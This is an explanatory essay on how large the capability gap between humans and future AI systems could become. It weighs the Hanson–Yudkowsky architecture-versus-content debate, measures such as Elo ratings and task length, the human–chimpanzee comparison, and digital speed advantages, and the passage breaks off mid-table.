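# How large the capability gap between humans and future AI systems could become

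## What the gap is and how its two sources are told apart

The capability gap between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference between what an AI system can do and what a stated human baseline can do. The baseline may be one person, the best expert or a large organised group. Machines have been ahead on some tasks, such as arithmetic and chess, for decades. How wide the gap could become across intellectual work in general is an open question. According to one long-running argument, it depends on where differences in ability come from.

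Suppose that a physician and a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next) both work on the records of a patient with a rare disease. The model takes in the whole file at once. Current models can ingest several books in seconds, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level. The physician reads perhaps 250 words a minute and can keep only a few items in mind at a time. These differences in speed and memory are differences of design. The model's training text may also have included case reports that the physician has never seen, which is a difference of learning. If she reads those reports, the difference of learning shrinks or disappears, but no amount of study will give her the model's reading speed.

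The argument generalises from cases like this one. People can read, practise or take lessons to acquire what another mind has learned, but they cannot acquire its design without rebuilding their brains. A gap that comes from learning should therefore close once people have the same material, while a gap that comes from design should last, and should widen as engineers improve the design. If so, knowing the source of a gap lets us predict roughly how large it will be and how long it will last.

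As it stands, the argument supports the claim about permanence better than the claim about size, because a difference in learning can matter more than a difference in design. For example, a person who has never learned any Hungarian cannot take part in a conversation in Hungarian, while slightly quicker reflexes, which come from design, usually make only a small difference.

It is also unclear what "can acquire" means. Genewein and colleagues report that collections of text for training language models have reached three trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 2.25 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need some 51,000 years to finish. She could learn any page of it but not all of it, because her reading speed and lifespan are limited, and both are part of her design. Machines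 escape part of this limit because an operator can copy a program together with everything it has stored, so every later copy starts with what the first one learned. A difference in learning can therefore result from a difference in design, which makes the two sources less independent than the argument requires.

### Architecture, content and scale

The older names for the two sources are "architecture" and "content". They come from a debate in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky held that a better architecture could open a very large gap quickly, while Hanson held that minds improve mostly by accumulating content.

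Hanson defined a system's content as its "small modular features" and its architecture as its "most important, least modular features". A feature is modular if one can add, remove or replace it without reworking the rest. A chess player who memorises one more opening adds a module, while a change in how the brain stores memories would affect everything the player does.

The definition stipulates that architecture is the most important part of a system, which was close to being the point in dispute. It also relies on the word "modular" alone to distinguish architecture from what is learned. Modularity is not quite the right test, because the argument about people and machines depends on whether a feature is fixed or acquired. For that argument, architectural differences come from fixed design, which includes the hardware, the learning algorithm and the built-in structure, while learned differences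 come from the knowledge, skills, concepts and strategies a system has acquired.

Hanson did not always count hardware. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate with Yudkowsky that year, Hanson (2011) described architectural insights as ones that would require restructured brains, so ordinary humans could not use them. He then excluded the advantages of silicon and self-modifiable code because all competing AI teams would have them. Excluding them makes sense for his question, which was whether one AI project could leave the others behind, but not for a comparison with people, who do not have silicon. Yudkowsky had already made a related point in a 2008 comment, where he said it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun one another than that AIs as a group will not outrun humans.

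The two men also drew the line between architecture and content in different places. When Yudkowsky offered a human baby as a case of raw data entering a good architecture, Hanson replied that genes give the baby a great deal of information about which patterns to expect and attend to. He counted this information as content, by which he meant anything within the architecture "that helps you focus attention well". Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), however, counts the knowledge that one should look for causal structure in the environment as architecture. An inborn habit of looking for causes is therefore content for Hanson and architecture for Yudkowsky. If the test is whether an individual acquires the feature in its lifetime, the habit is architecture. But the habit evolved over millions of years, so whether it is "fixed" depends on the period considered.

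Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, make the two sources even harder to tell apart. A programmer writes a short piece of code that defines the network's layers and learning rule. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Minimal code for a language model is several hundred lines long, or tens of kilobytes. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, about ten million times the size of the code.

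By origin, such a system is almost all content, because its weights come from training. By Hanson's own test, however, the weights look more like architecture, since no one can copy a single fact from one network into a network of a different build as one would copy a file. Developers also usually freeze the weights when training ends, after which they work as a fixed design for everyone who uses the model. An engineer can load the weights onto a second machine in minutes, but a human reader can do nothing with 175 billion numbers. People can acquire only the part of the learning that someone manages to put into words, diagrams or examples. The argument therefore treats "learned" and "available to humans" as one property when they are separate.

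Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of public notes on AI alignment, proposes distinguishing the top-level algorithm, which a person writes, from the lower-level algorithms it discovers. The top level may be simple and very important, while the lower level contains a great deal of detail. Yudkowsky could then be right that a compact insight makes the difference, and Hanson could also be right that nearly everything inside the finished mind is content.

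The same notes leave open whether progress from more computing or more data counts as design or learning. Such progress comes from scale, which includes the amount of computing, the number of neurons or parameters, and the quantity of training data. A programmer who raises the number of layers in a network from 10 to 100 changes one figure in the code and adds no new idea, yet the larger network may do things that the smaller one cannot. Training data is closer to learning and the number of parameters is closer to design, but the computing used for training belongs to neither. Hanson treated scale as a separate category when he predicted that the capacities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with architectural innovations as minor additions. A person's number of neurons is almost fixed, much like their architecture, whereas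 an AI developer with a larger budget can buy more scale. Classifying scale as either design or learning in advance would therefore settle much of the dispute by definition.

### The human side of the comparison

The size of the gap also depends on which humans the system is compared with. Definitions of superintelligence, a system far above humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, differ considerably on this point. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, measured his "ultraintelligent machine" against the cleverest individual. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom required performance greatly above that of humans in virtually all domains of interest. He also described two much higher levels, one at which a system matches the combined intellect of humanity and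 a further one, "strong superintelligence", at which it vastly exceeds that.

Genewein and colleagues use two baselines. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all of them. Specifically, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and should need at most a tenth of the time. Twenty thousand such experts would together put in 200,000 years of work. A system could be far more capable than the median human, and more capable than any individual human, and still fall well short of this standard.

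Each of these baselines depends on which tools people are allowed to use. A computer far outperforms a person who multiplies two twenty-digit numbers in her head, but the gap disappears if she has a calculator. Education, textbooks and software have the same effect over decades, so the human baseline moves. Genewein and colleagues note that humans could in principle match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and then letting it do the work. To rule this out, they allow their imagined experts only the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010.

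A frozen baseline makes comparisons stable, but it measures AI against people as they were when the baseline was set. Someone who wants to know whether human scientists will still have a role in 2035 needs the moving baseline, which is people with the best tools they can control. The same report considers a definition that suits this question: a system is superintelligent when it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. The report does not adopt this definition, partly because it could set a much higher bar, since people who amplify themselves with AI might keep adding something for a long time. The report also predicts that AI systems will gain disproportionately from faster computers, although people will gain too. If that is right, better tools raise the human baseline but do not necessarily keep the gap constant.

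### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense, as humans are smarter than other animals in ways those animals could not match even with more time.

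The forms do not substitute for one another at a fixed rate. Yudkowsky observed that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred researchers do in a hundred years, although both groups put in ten thousand years of labour. Some results depend on earlier ones, and a faster mind can work through them sooner, but adding people does not shorten the sequence. Greater speed or numbers may not produce an idea that no member of the group can form. Bostrom thought that any one of the three forms could still build the other two in time, so the distinction matters most for what a system can do directly.

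Speed comes from design, through hardware and efficient software. Collective superiority comes largely from scale, together with whatever arrangement lets the members work together. Either architecture or content could explain superior quality, because a mind may form better ideas thanks to its structure or thanks to the concepts it has already learned. Whether the source of a gap predicts its size is easiest to answer for speed and hardest for quality.

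### Ways to express a gap

The simplest measure of the gap is a speed ratio. Yudkowsky noted that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. A mind a million times as fast as a human one would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. But a machine with faster components may not think faster by the same ratio, since it may need many more steps for the same thought. Comparing how long humans and machines take to complete whole tasks avoids this problem, but this only works for tasks that both can complete. It leaves out tasks that only one can do because its thinking is better, not just faster.

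Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a third of the computing has the same effect as tripling the hardware. The measure works well for comparing generations of AI but poorly for comparing AI with people, because a human value would require an agreed estimate of how much computing a brain performs and how efficiently. It also measures a system's inputs, and capabilities may not grow at the same rate. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

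Games offer a measure of results. The Elo rating, which chess federations use to rank players, turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For players with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of player A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1, and E_A = 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.909, or odds of ten to one. A lead of 800 points gives 0.990. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction, and it is meaningless to call a player with 3,000 points "twice as good" as one with 1,500. A rating also applies only to one game and one pool of opponents. A 400-point lead implies odds of ten to one in both chess and Go, but it does not represent the same amount of ability in each.

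One can also express a lead as a multiple of the human range, the spread between a weak or median performer and the best one. In an invented chess example, a median club player is rated 1,500, a champion 2,800 and a program 3,450. The program leads the champion by 650 points, half of the human range of 1,300. If the range starts from a beginner at 500 instead, the same lead is only 28 per cent of it. The multiple is intuitive because it compares the machine's lead with differences that people know from experience, but it depends heavily on who is chosen as the weak end of the range. Any defect in the underlying scale also affects the multiple.

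For practical work, researchers measure capability by the length of tasks a system can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorts tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them and finds the length at which a system succeeds half the time. The result is easy to understand because it is in minutes or hours, but it changes with the success rate chosen. Human time is also a loose guide to difficulty, since copying out a long register by hand takes days but very little ability. The measure cannot be applied to tasks that no person can complete, because there is no human completion time to use.

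None of these is a ratio scale of intelligence, meaning one with a true zero and equal units, on which "ten times as intelligent" would be as meaningful as "ten times as heavy". No accepted scale of that kind exists. The best-known theoretical candidate, the Legg-Hutter score, averages an agent's rewards over all computable tasks and is uncomputable. IQ tests do not provide such a scale either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can already score above the human average on them, and that these scores do not establish general ability in a machine, whatever they indicate in people.

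Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a better test would help. Building a single score would require dividing cognition into types of task, weighting the types, measuring performance on each and combining the results. One way of doing this might score a system at 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, might give it a very different number. This affects claims about growth as well as size, because if no single quantity exists, intelligence cannot rise exponentially, though effective compute or a particular benchmark score can.

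Large gaps could still exist, and people could still recognise them. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence is not a single number but argues that humans far surpass chimpanzees all the same. In support of this argument, a system that does better than another on every task in a set comes out ahead however one weights the tasks, so the arbitrariness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe does not affect the order. Definitions that require superiority in "virtually all" domains come close to this condition, so we can use them to tell which side is ahead. The size of the lead has to be measured separately for each task, in whatever units the task allows.

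## The case that a better design of mind could open a very large gap

Good's 1965 argument for a very large gap is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed the cleverest person at every such activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then build a better successor, which could build a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and Soares share this view, and Yudkowsky has given reasons to think a designer could improve a lot on the human brain.

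How large a gap self-improvement opens depends on how much each redesign adds. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of ability on some scale and each later one adds half as much as the last. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20. If each redesign adds at least as much as the last, the total has no such limit. Good's argument is therefore incomplete without evidence about how much better than a human brain a mind could be, and how hard the improvements are to find. Yudkowsky's main evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

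### The argument from chimpanzees

In the 2011 debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in their book, Yudkowsky argued roughly as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have nearly the same structure.
2. The two lineages separated about five million years ago, which gave evolution too little time to build much complex new machinery.
3. Humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees.
4. Small changes in the design of a brain can therefore produce vast differences in capability.
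5. More changes of this kind are possible, so a better-designed AI could stand as far above humans as humans stand above chimpanzees.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky said that brain scans show almost exactly the same areas in humans and chimpanzees, with some areas larger in humans. Humans may also have one type of neuron that chimpanzees lack or have only in tiny numbers.

The second premise depends on how fast natural selection can work. If two parents have sixteen children and only two of them reproduce, selection has cut the number by a factor of eight, which is three bits of information. Yudkowsky cited an estimate that evolution is limited to about one bit per generation. At 25 years per generation, five million years is 200,000 generations, or 25 kilobytes at one bit each. This figure is very rough, since he mentioned another calculation that allows a faster rate, but it helps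 explain why he called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake".

Few people would dispute the third premise. Chimpanzees have skills that humans lack, such as drawing ants out of a nest with a branch, but they don't outperform humans in any field of science.

The fourth step is less secure, because it attributes the difference to design rather than to brain size or culture. In *New report*, his outline of a longer 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks how much of the credit belongs to humans being individually smarter and how much to a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge. In the debate he used the example of Kanzi, a bonobo (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee) who picked up human skills as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his mother. Kanzi learned a surprising amount but did not go on to do science. His case suggests that access to human knowledge is not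 enough without a brain that can take it in. It does not rule out that the ability to take in knowledge was the only important difference between humans and other apes.

The argument depends most on its fifth step. The earlier steps, even if true, show only that one past change brought a huge return. A species that has learned to pass on any idea it can put into words cannot make the same gain again. In the debate, Hanson was willing to suppose that some change of architecture had made culture possible, but he asked how many more such changes there were. Yudkowsky answered that one or two would be enough. He also guessed that researchers still lacked about ten major insights, but he meant insights needed to build an AI at all, not how far an AI could then surpass people.

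Bostrom offers better support for this step in *Superintelligence*. Humans started a civilisation soon after becoming clever enough to do so, and evolution has had little time to improve the brain since. Humans are therefore probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started one. The human brain is thus unlikely to be the best possible design, but the argument gives no estimate of how much better the best one would be.

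### Six reasons and six replies

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson listed and answered six reasons Yudkowsky had given for thinking that powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered.

One reason was that human mental abilities share a strong common factor, which IQ tests try to measure. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, as one would expect if all these abilities depended on some general feature of the brain. Hanson replied that the correlation could have other causes. People with different talents may tend to have children together, abilities may support one another, or a chemical resource may affect the whole brain. He saw little reason to think that people with high IQs have an architectural feature that others lack.

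Yudkowsky's own account of genetics supports Hanson here. Suppose a complex piece of brain machinery requires ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about 0.1 per cent of people (0.5^10) would have all ten, so evolution cannot build such machinery in only part of a species. Yudkowsky concluded that healthy people all have the same complex machinery. Differences in IQ must then come from smaller variations on one design.

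Yudkowsky also pointed to specific failures of human reasoning. In the Wason selection task, people see cards with a number on one side and a letter on the other, and must choose which to turn over to check the rule that every even number has a vowel on its back. The right choice is the even numbers and the consonants, and most people get it wrong. Hanson answered that any mind must trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that such errors may do little harm in typical real choices. He agreed that cheaper computing will make future minds more reliable but did not count this as a new architectural insight. For a comparison with people, his concession matters more than whether the gain counts as architectural, because cheaper computing does not make human brains more reliable.

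Two more reasons were that humans have completely dominated chimpanzees and that no chimpanzee can work as a scientist in human society. Hanson attributed the dominance to culture, which language and free hands helped humans to accumulate. On science, he replied that people with low IQs cannot work at the top of society either, although nobody has reason to think they lack a special architecture. He explained the absence of chimpanzees from simpler jobs by their temperament, since most animals refuse to take orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson said only that laboratories have many roles that need little intelligence. The appeal to temperament is not very convincing, because it may explain why chimpanzees do not do simple laboratory work but does not explain why none could design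 an experiment.

Yudkowsky also cited the invention of science, because one set of methods brought progress in many different fields. Hanson answered that science needed enough people communicating with one another, and that earlier attempts had probably been too small. It did not need any change in the brain. He seems right, and the example also weakens the link between a mind's design and the size of the capability gap, because science enormously increased what people could do and they acquired it by learning.

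The last reason was that researchers who aimed at general intelligence focused on architecture and shared little content. Hanson replied that these researchers were a small group, that most AI researchers collected small insights, and that universities discouraged the large team projects that content requires. Researchers' choice of projects in 2011 is weak evidence for either side.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about the source of the gap than about its eventual size. Hanson granted that a box the size of a human brain could be vastly more powerful than a brain, but he would call most of what was in it content, and he expected people to build it up through many small improvements. When an audience member asked whether someone with a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could take over the present world, Hanson said he had no doubt of it. One can therefore reject most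 of Yudkowsky's case for undiscovered architecture and still expect a very large gap.

### Whether the human range is narrow

Because human brains are so similar, Yudkowsky puts a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that runs from mice upwards, with both far above a chimpanzee. The human range would then be a small part of the range of possible minds, and AI would cross it quickly. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates the idea with invented dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein the next day.

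AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, looked at how long programs took to cross the human range on particular tasks. In English draughts, they took over 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Chess took around 50 years, and Go took over 30, up to 2017 (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). In the video game StarCraft, programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). In image classification, they took over 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image*, 2020).

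Most of these crossings took far longer than they should have if the range of human ability is narrow. Alexander, who had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, considered several explanations. Human brains may have evolved for tasks quite unlike chess and may play it so inefficiently that beginners use little of the brain's real power. But self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers when he wrote, and driving relies on abilities that evolution did shape. Programs may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average falls within the human range. Alexander accepted this but was surprised that the average fell there so often.

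The similarity of human brains may also be a poor guide to how widely human ability ranges, and AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects inferring one from the other. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, whom Alexander quotes, points out that breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that this does not make the machine easy to design or improve. Similarly, harmful mutations could create large differences in ability between people with almost identical brains, and those differences would be weak evidence of how much effort it takes to build a better brain.

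Crossing times are also an imperfect test because Yudkowsky's claim is about differences between human minds, while the case studies compare beginners with champions, who differ mostly in practice. A chess beginner and a grandmaster could have been born with identical brains. The slow crossings therefore show that learned differences cover a wide range of performance, but they are weaker evidence about how much inborn differences matter. Crossing times also depend on how fast computers improved and how hard people worked on each game.

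The width of the range also depends on the units. *how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an online discussion, opens with the argument that on many tasks the median practitioner is closer to a complete beginner than to the best. A commenter there cited the psychologist David Wechsler's 1935 finding that, where an ability has a ratio scale, the best of a thousand people often scores only two or three times as high as the worst. These observations are compatible because a small ratio in ability can produce a total difference in results, as when a runner who is twice as fast as another wins every race.

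General-purpose models have crossed parts of the range much faster than the game programs did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the best score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose 48.9 percentage points in a year to 87.7 per cent in December 2024, above the expert baseline. In competitive programming, OpenAI's o1 model of 2024 ranked in the 89th percentile on questions from the contest site Codeforces, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). By 2025, only around 200 active Codeforces users still had a higher rating than the best AI coders, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025).

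The two Codeforces figures suggest that AI passed most of the top tenth of contestants within about a year, though they don't give an exact crossing time because they may use different measures. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction better than chess does. But MacAskill and Moorhouse caution that contests leave out much of real research, such as choosing between directions and coordinating with other teams.

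We can't infer how far AI can go beyond the human range from how quickly it crosses that range. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it, but explicitly leaves aside how much space lies above. Alexander noted that a wide range could even be bad news for humans. If evolution raised people so far above other animals in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. AI would then take longer to cross the human range but could still go far beyond it.

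### Advantages of digital systems

An AI system could also outdo people simply because it runs on a computer, without any new insight into thinking. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more or faster computing. The table below adds an estimate, not in their work, of how far people could make up for each advantage.

| Advantage | What it allows | What people could do about it |
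|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books in seconds | Partly offset it: search tools and summaries reduce what one has to read, but not the time needed to read it |
| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or along more lines at once | Partly offset it: software handles routine steps and larger teams add parallel work, but nobody's own thinking speeds up much |
| Working memory and memorisation | Holding far more in mind and storing large parts of the internet | Largely offset the storage with notes and databases, but not the limit on what one can consider at once |
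| Substrate independence | Moving to better hardware, even during operation | Very little |
| Lossless replication | Copying a system with everything it has learned | Very little: teaching passes on only part of a person's skill and takes years |
| Sharing of experience | Exchanging records, and between identical copies even the signals that drive learning | Partly offset it through writing and video, which lose much of the detail |

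Tools and study help people most with storage and least with copying and moving a mind. Practice helps a little with working memory, since experts learn to treat familiar patterns as single items. The gap will also be smaller wherever people can give a task to a machine they control, though the machine then does more of the work.

Digital systems have drawbacks too. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and that a system may not be able to learn how to act from a record of someone else's experience alone. They also discuss a suggestion by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without this limit may form shallower abstractions or very different ones. Genewein and colleagues think that training on human data gives models at least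 some human abstractions, but leave open whether it gives them enough.

They conclude that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. This is a good argument for a gap in speed, numbers and coordination. It does not show that any single system would have better ideas, because nothing in the list improves the quality of reasoning.

### Thinking 10,000 times faster

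Yudkowsky and Soares put a number on the advantage in speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the companion site to their book. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. With one billion switches, the ratio is ten million. They then suppose that the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another. The advantage in speed is

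10^9 / (10^2 × 10^3) = 10^4,

or 10,000. A mind with that advantage would get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes.

Only operations that have to happen in sequence reduce the figure. Representing the state of one neuron might take hundreds of transistors, but they can all switch at the same time, so they make the machine larger without making it slower. The assumption of 1,000 sequential steps is therefore the important one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it generous, but it covers only the information that a spike passes on, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They acknowledge that scientists do not agree on how much computation this takes, but say they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand sequential steps.

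The estimated speedup shrinks in proportion to the number of steps assumed for each spike. If each spike took 100,000 steps, the machine would be 100 times as fast as a person, and at ten million steps it would have no speed advantage. The estimate also assumes that someone knows which computation to run and can build enough hardware to run it in parallel without long delays for moving data. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a simple version with fixed circuits that would run at transistor speed, but they say it could not learn and probably would not do the work of a brain.

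The figure is thus an estimate of what existing hardware could do in principle. It does not predict how fast any particular AI system will think, and it covers only speed, not the quality of the ideas.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a strong lead in only one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, because groups with slightly better technology and planning have often come to dominate others. They give the Spanish conquistadors as an example, and note that the two sides did not differ significantly in brain architecture or size. The example supports their claim about power, but the conquistadors' advantage was learned.

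### No known ceiling at the human level

Shah and colleagues, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, defend the more modest assumption that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable humans. They call this assumption "no human ceiling" and support it with three claims.

The first claim is that AI already outperforms every human at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the structure of proteins. The chess example compares a program rated 3643 in 2024 with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest rating any human has reached. A lead of 761 points gives the program an expected score of 98.8 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the ratings of programs and people come from separate pools of opponents.

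Their second claim is that AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman performance should spread to more tasks. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess, while a single model now handles programming, mathematics and science questions.

The third claim is that nobody has given a principled reason why progress should stop at the level of the best humans. Shah and colleagues looked for such reasons and found none, though they admit this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal". They add that many superhuman programs use methods quite unlike human ones, and that more computing has so far come with more capability.

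These claims make a good case for some gap, but a much weaker one for a very large gap. Even if there is no barrier exactly at the human level, there could be one slightly above it. Someone who expects a large gap can reply that nothing in physics singles out human ability, so a ceiling just above it would be a strange coincidence. This reply is reasonable, but it addresses only where the ceiling is, not how hard it is to approach. If every further gain required ten times as much computing as the last, progress could become very slow while the gap was still modest.

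Shah and colleagues do not rely on a very large gap either. Their plans focus on systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave superintelligence to later research. But they point out that AI could achieve results qualitatively beyond those of humans simply by applying present human abilities at much greater scale and speed. The advantages of digital hardware might be enough to produce such results, even without a better design of mind.

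## The case that accumulated knowledge makes most of the difference

The advantages of digital hardware would matter less if ability consisted mainly of knowledge that takes a long time to gather, as Hanson thinks it does. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he gives five reasons to think that powerful insights into the design of minds are rare.

### Many small improvements

One reason comes from research on innovation in general. Hanson argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, while ideas with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many small ones to make them work. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it at once would need an exceptionally wide scope. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compared AI with locomotives and academic research. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from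 about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. In every academic field, the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations.

Hanson also pointed to the history of economic growth. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the rate of growth, but did not immediately increase the population the world could support. He attributed the faster growth to better ways of spreading innovations, and concluded that any early change in the human brain must mainly have helped people pass on what they had discovered.

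His other reasons came from AI research. He reported that older researchers saw most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. Most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and recent ones, such as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, combined many small contributions. Yudkowsky admired Doug Lenat's program Eurisko, but Lenat had concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand.

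If this view is right, sudden leaps in capability are unlikely. Suppose, for example, that a mind has 1,000 equal skills and its intelligence is its average performance across them. An insight that doubles one skill raises the average by only 0.1 per cent. Designers would need to double every skill to double the average.

The example assumes that no insight helps with all the skills at once. Yudkowsky objected in the 2011 debate that even if minds require a lot of content, Hanson's argument works only if there is no master trick for learning or producing it. A trick that doubled the speed of learning, for example, would help with all 1,000 skills. Hanson's evidence makes such a trick less likely but can't exclude it, since a very rare event will have few precedents. Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of big single innovations could change his mind, as could evidence of important architectural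 differences between human brains and those of other primates.

### Culture and the comparison with chimpanzees

Hanson attributed human dominance over chimpanzees to culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich develops that explanation in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. He argues that people succeed because they inherit techniques that no individual could have invented, and that without this inheritance a human is not much more intelligent than an ape.

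One contributor to the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* recounts some of Henrich's evidence. Chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory and in some games that reward unpredictable play. European explorers got into serious trouble in places where hunter-gatherers lived well, unless they could learn from the locals. Some isolated societies lost the ability to make complex things such as boats when their population fell too low, although their brains had not changed.

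Henrich explains the growth of the human brain with a feedback loop. Once a group has useful techniques, such as cooking, individuals who learn them well leave more descendants, so natural selection favours larger brains and better social learning. Better learners then preserve the techniques and add to them. Most species never enter the loop, because the drawbacks of a large brain outweigh its benefits until there are techniques to learn, and a species needs large brains to accumulate techniques. Henrich speculates that life on the ground got human ancestors past this obstacle by freeing their hands and bringing them together in larger groups.

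A simple model shows how a modest change in learning could have such a large effect. Suppose each generation makes k discoveries and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. The stock of knowledge S stops growing when S = k + rS, which gives

S = k / (1 − r).

A species that passes on half its knowledge (r = 0.5) ends up with a stock of 2k, or two generations' worth of discoveries. The stock is 10k at r = 0.9 and 100k at r = 0.99, and it grows without limit if nothing is lost. Individuals are equally inventive in all these cases. Hanson described a similar threshold when he said that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support.

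In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that modern humans differ from chimpanzees because they have symbolic language and because each generation improves the technology of the last. In his view, both were steps from none to some, or "zero-to-one" differences, which no later mind, including an AI, can repeat. Chimpanzees have no physics, but humans can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so an AI could only make those predictions slightly better. Vinding adds that an educated person can work out a good deal about any future intelligence from physics, economics and game theory, whereas a chimpanzee can understand almost nothing of human politics.

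Other animals give this view some support, because greater intelligence does not reliably bring them dominance. The opening post in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees do not dominate the less intelligent leopards and lions they live alongside, which quite often kill them. The post suggests that humans crossed some qualitative divide, and it leaves open whether another one separates humans from future AI.

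People could start to accumulate knowledge only once, as Vinding says, but later improvements need not be smaller. In the model, raising r from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the stock of knowledge by ten, just as raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 does. The conquistadors and the peoples they defeated all had language and cumulative technology, yet the difference between them was enough for conquest. Vinding's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that AI must be incomprehensible to people than against the idea that it could be far more powerful than they are.

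He also uses chess to argue that the best humans leave little room for improvement. He cites estimates that perfect play would earn a rating of about 3600, some 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, while about 2,500 points separate Carlsen from a beginner. But the 2024 chess program that Shah and colleagues cite is already rated above 3600, so the estimate may well be too low, though ratings of programs and people are only roughly comparable.

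### What children can do that apes cannot

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should outperform apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. If their advantage lies in learning from others, they should do better on social tasks and about as well as apes on the rest until schooling takes effect. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, who were ten years old on average, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, who were six on average.

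Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward as its hiding place moved. The other six were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
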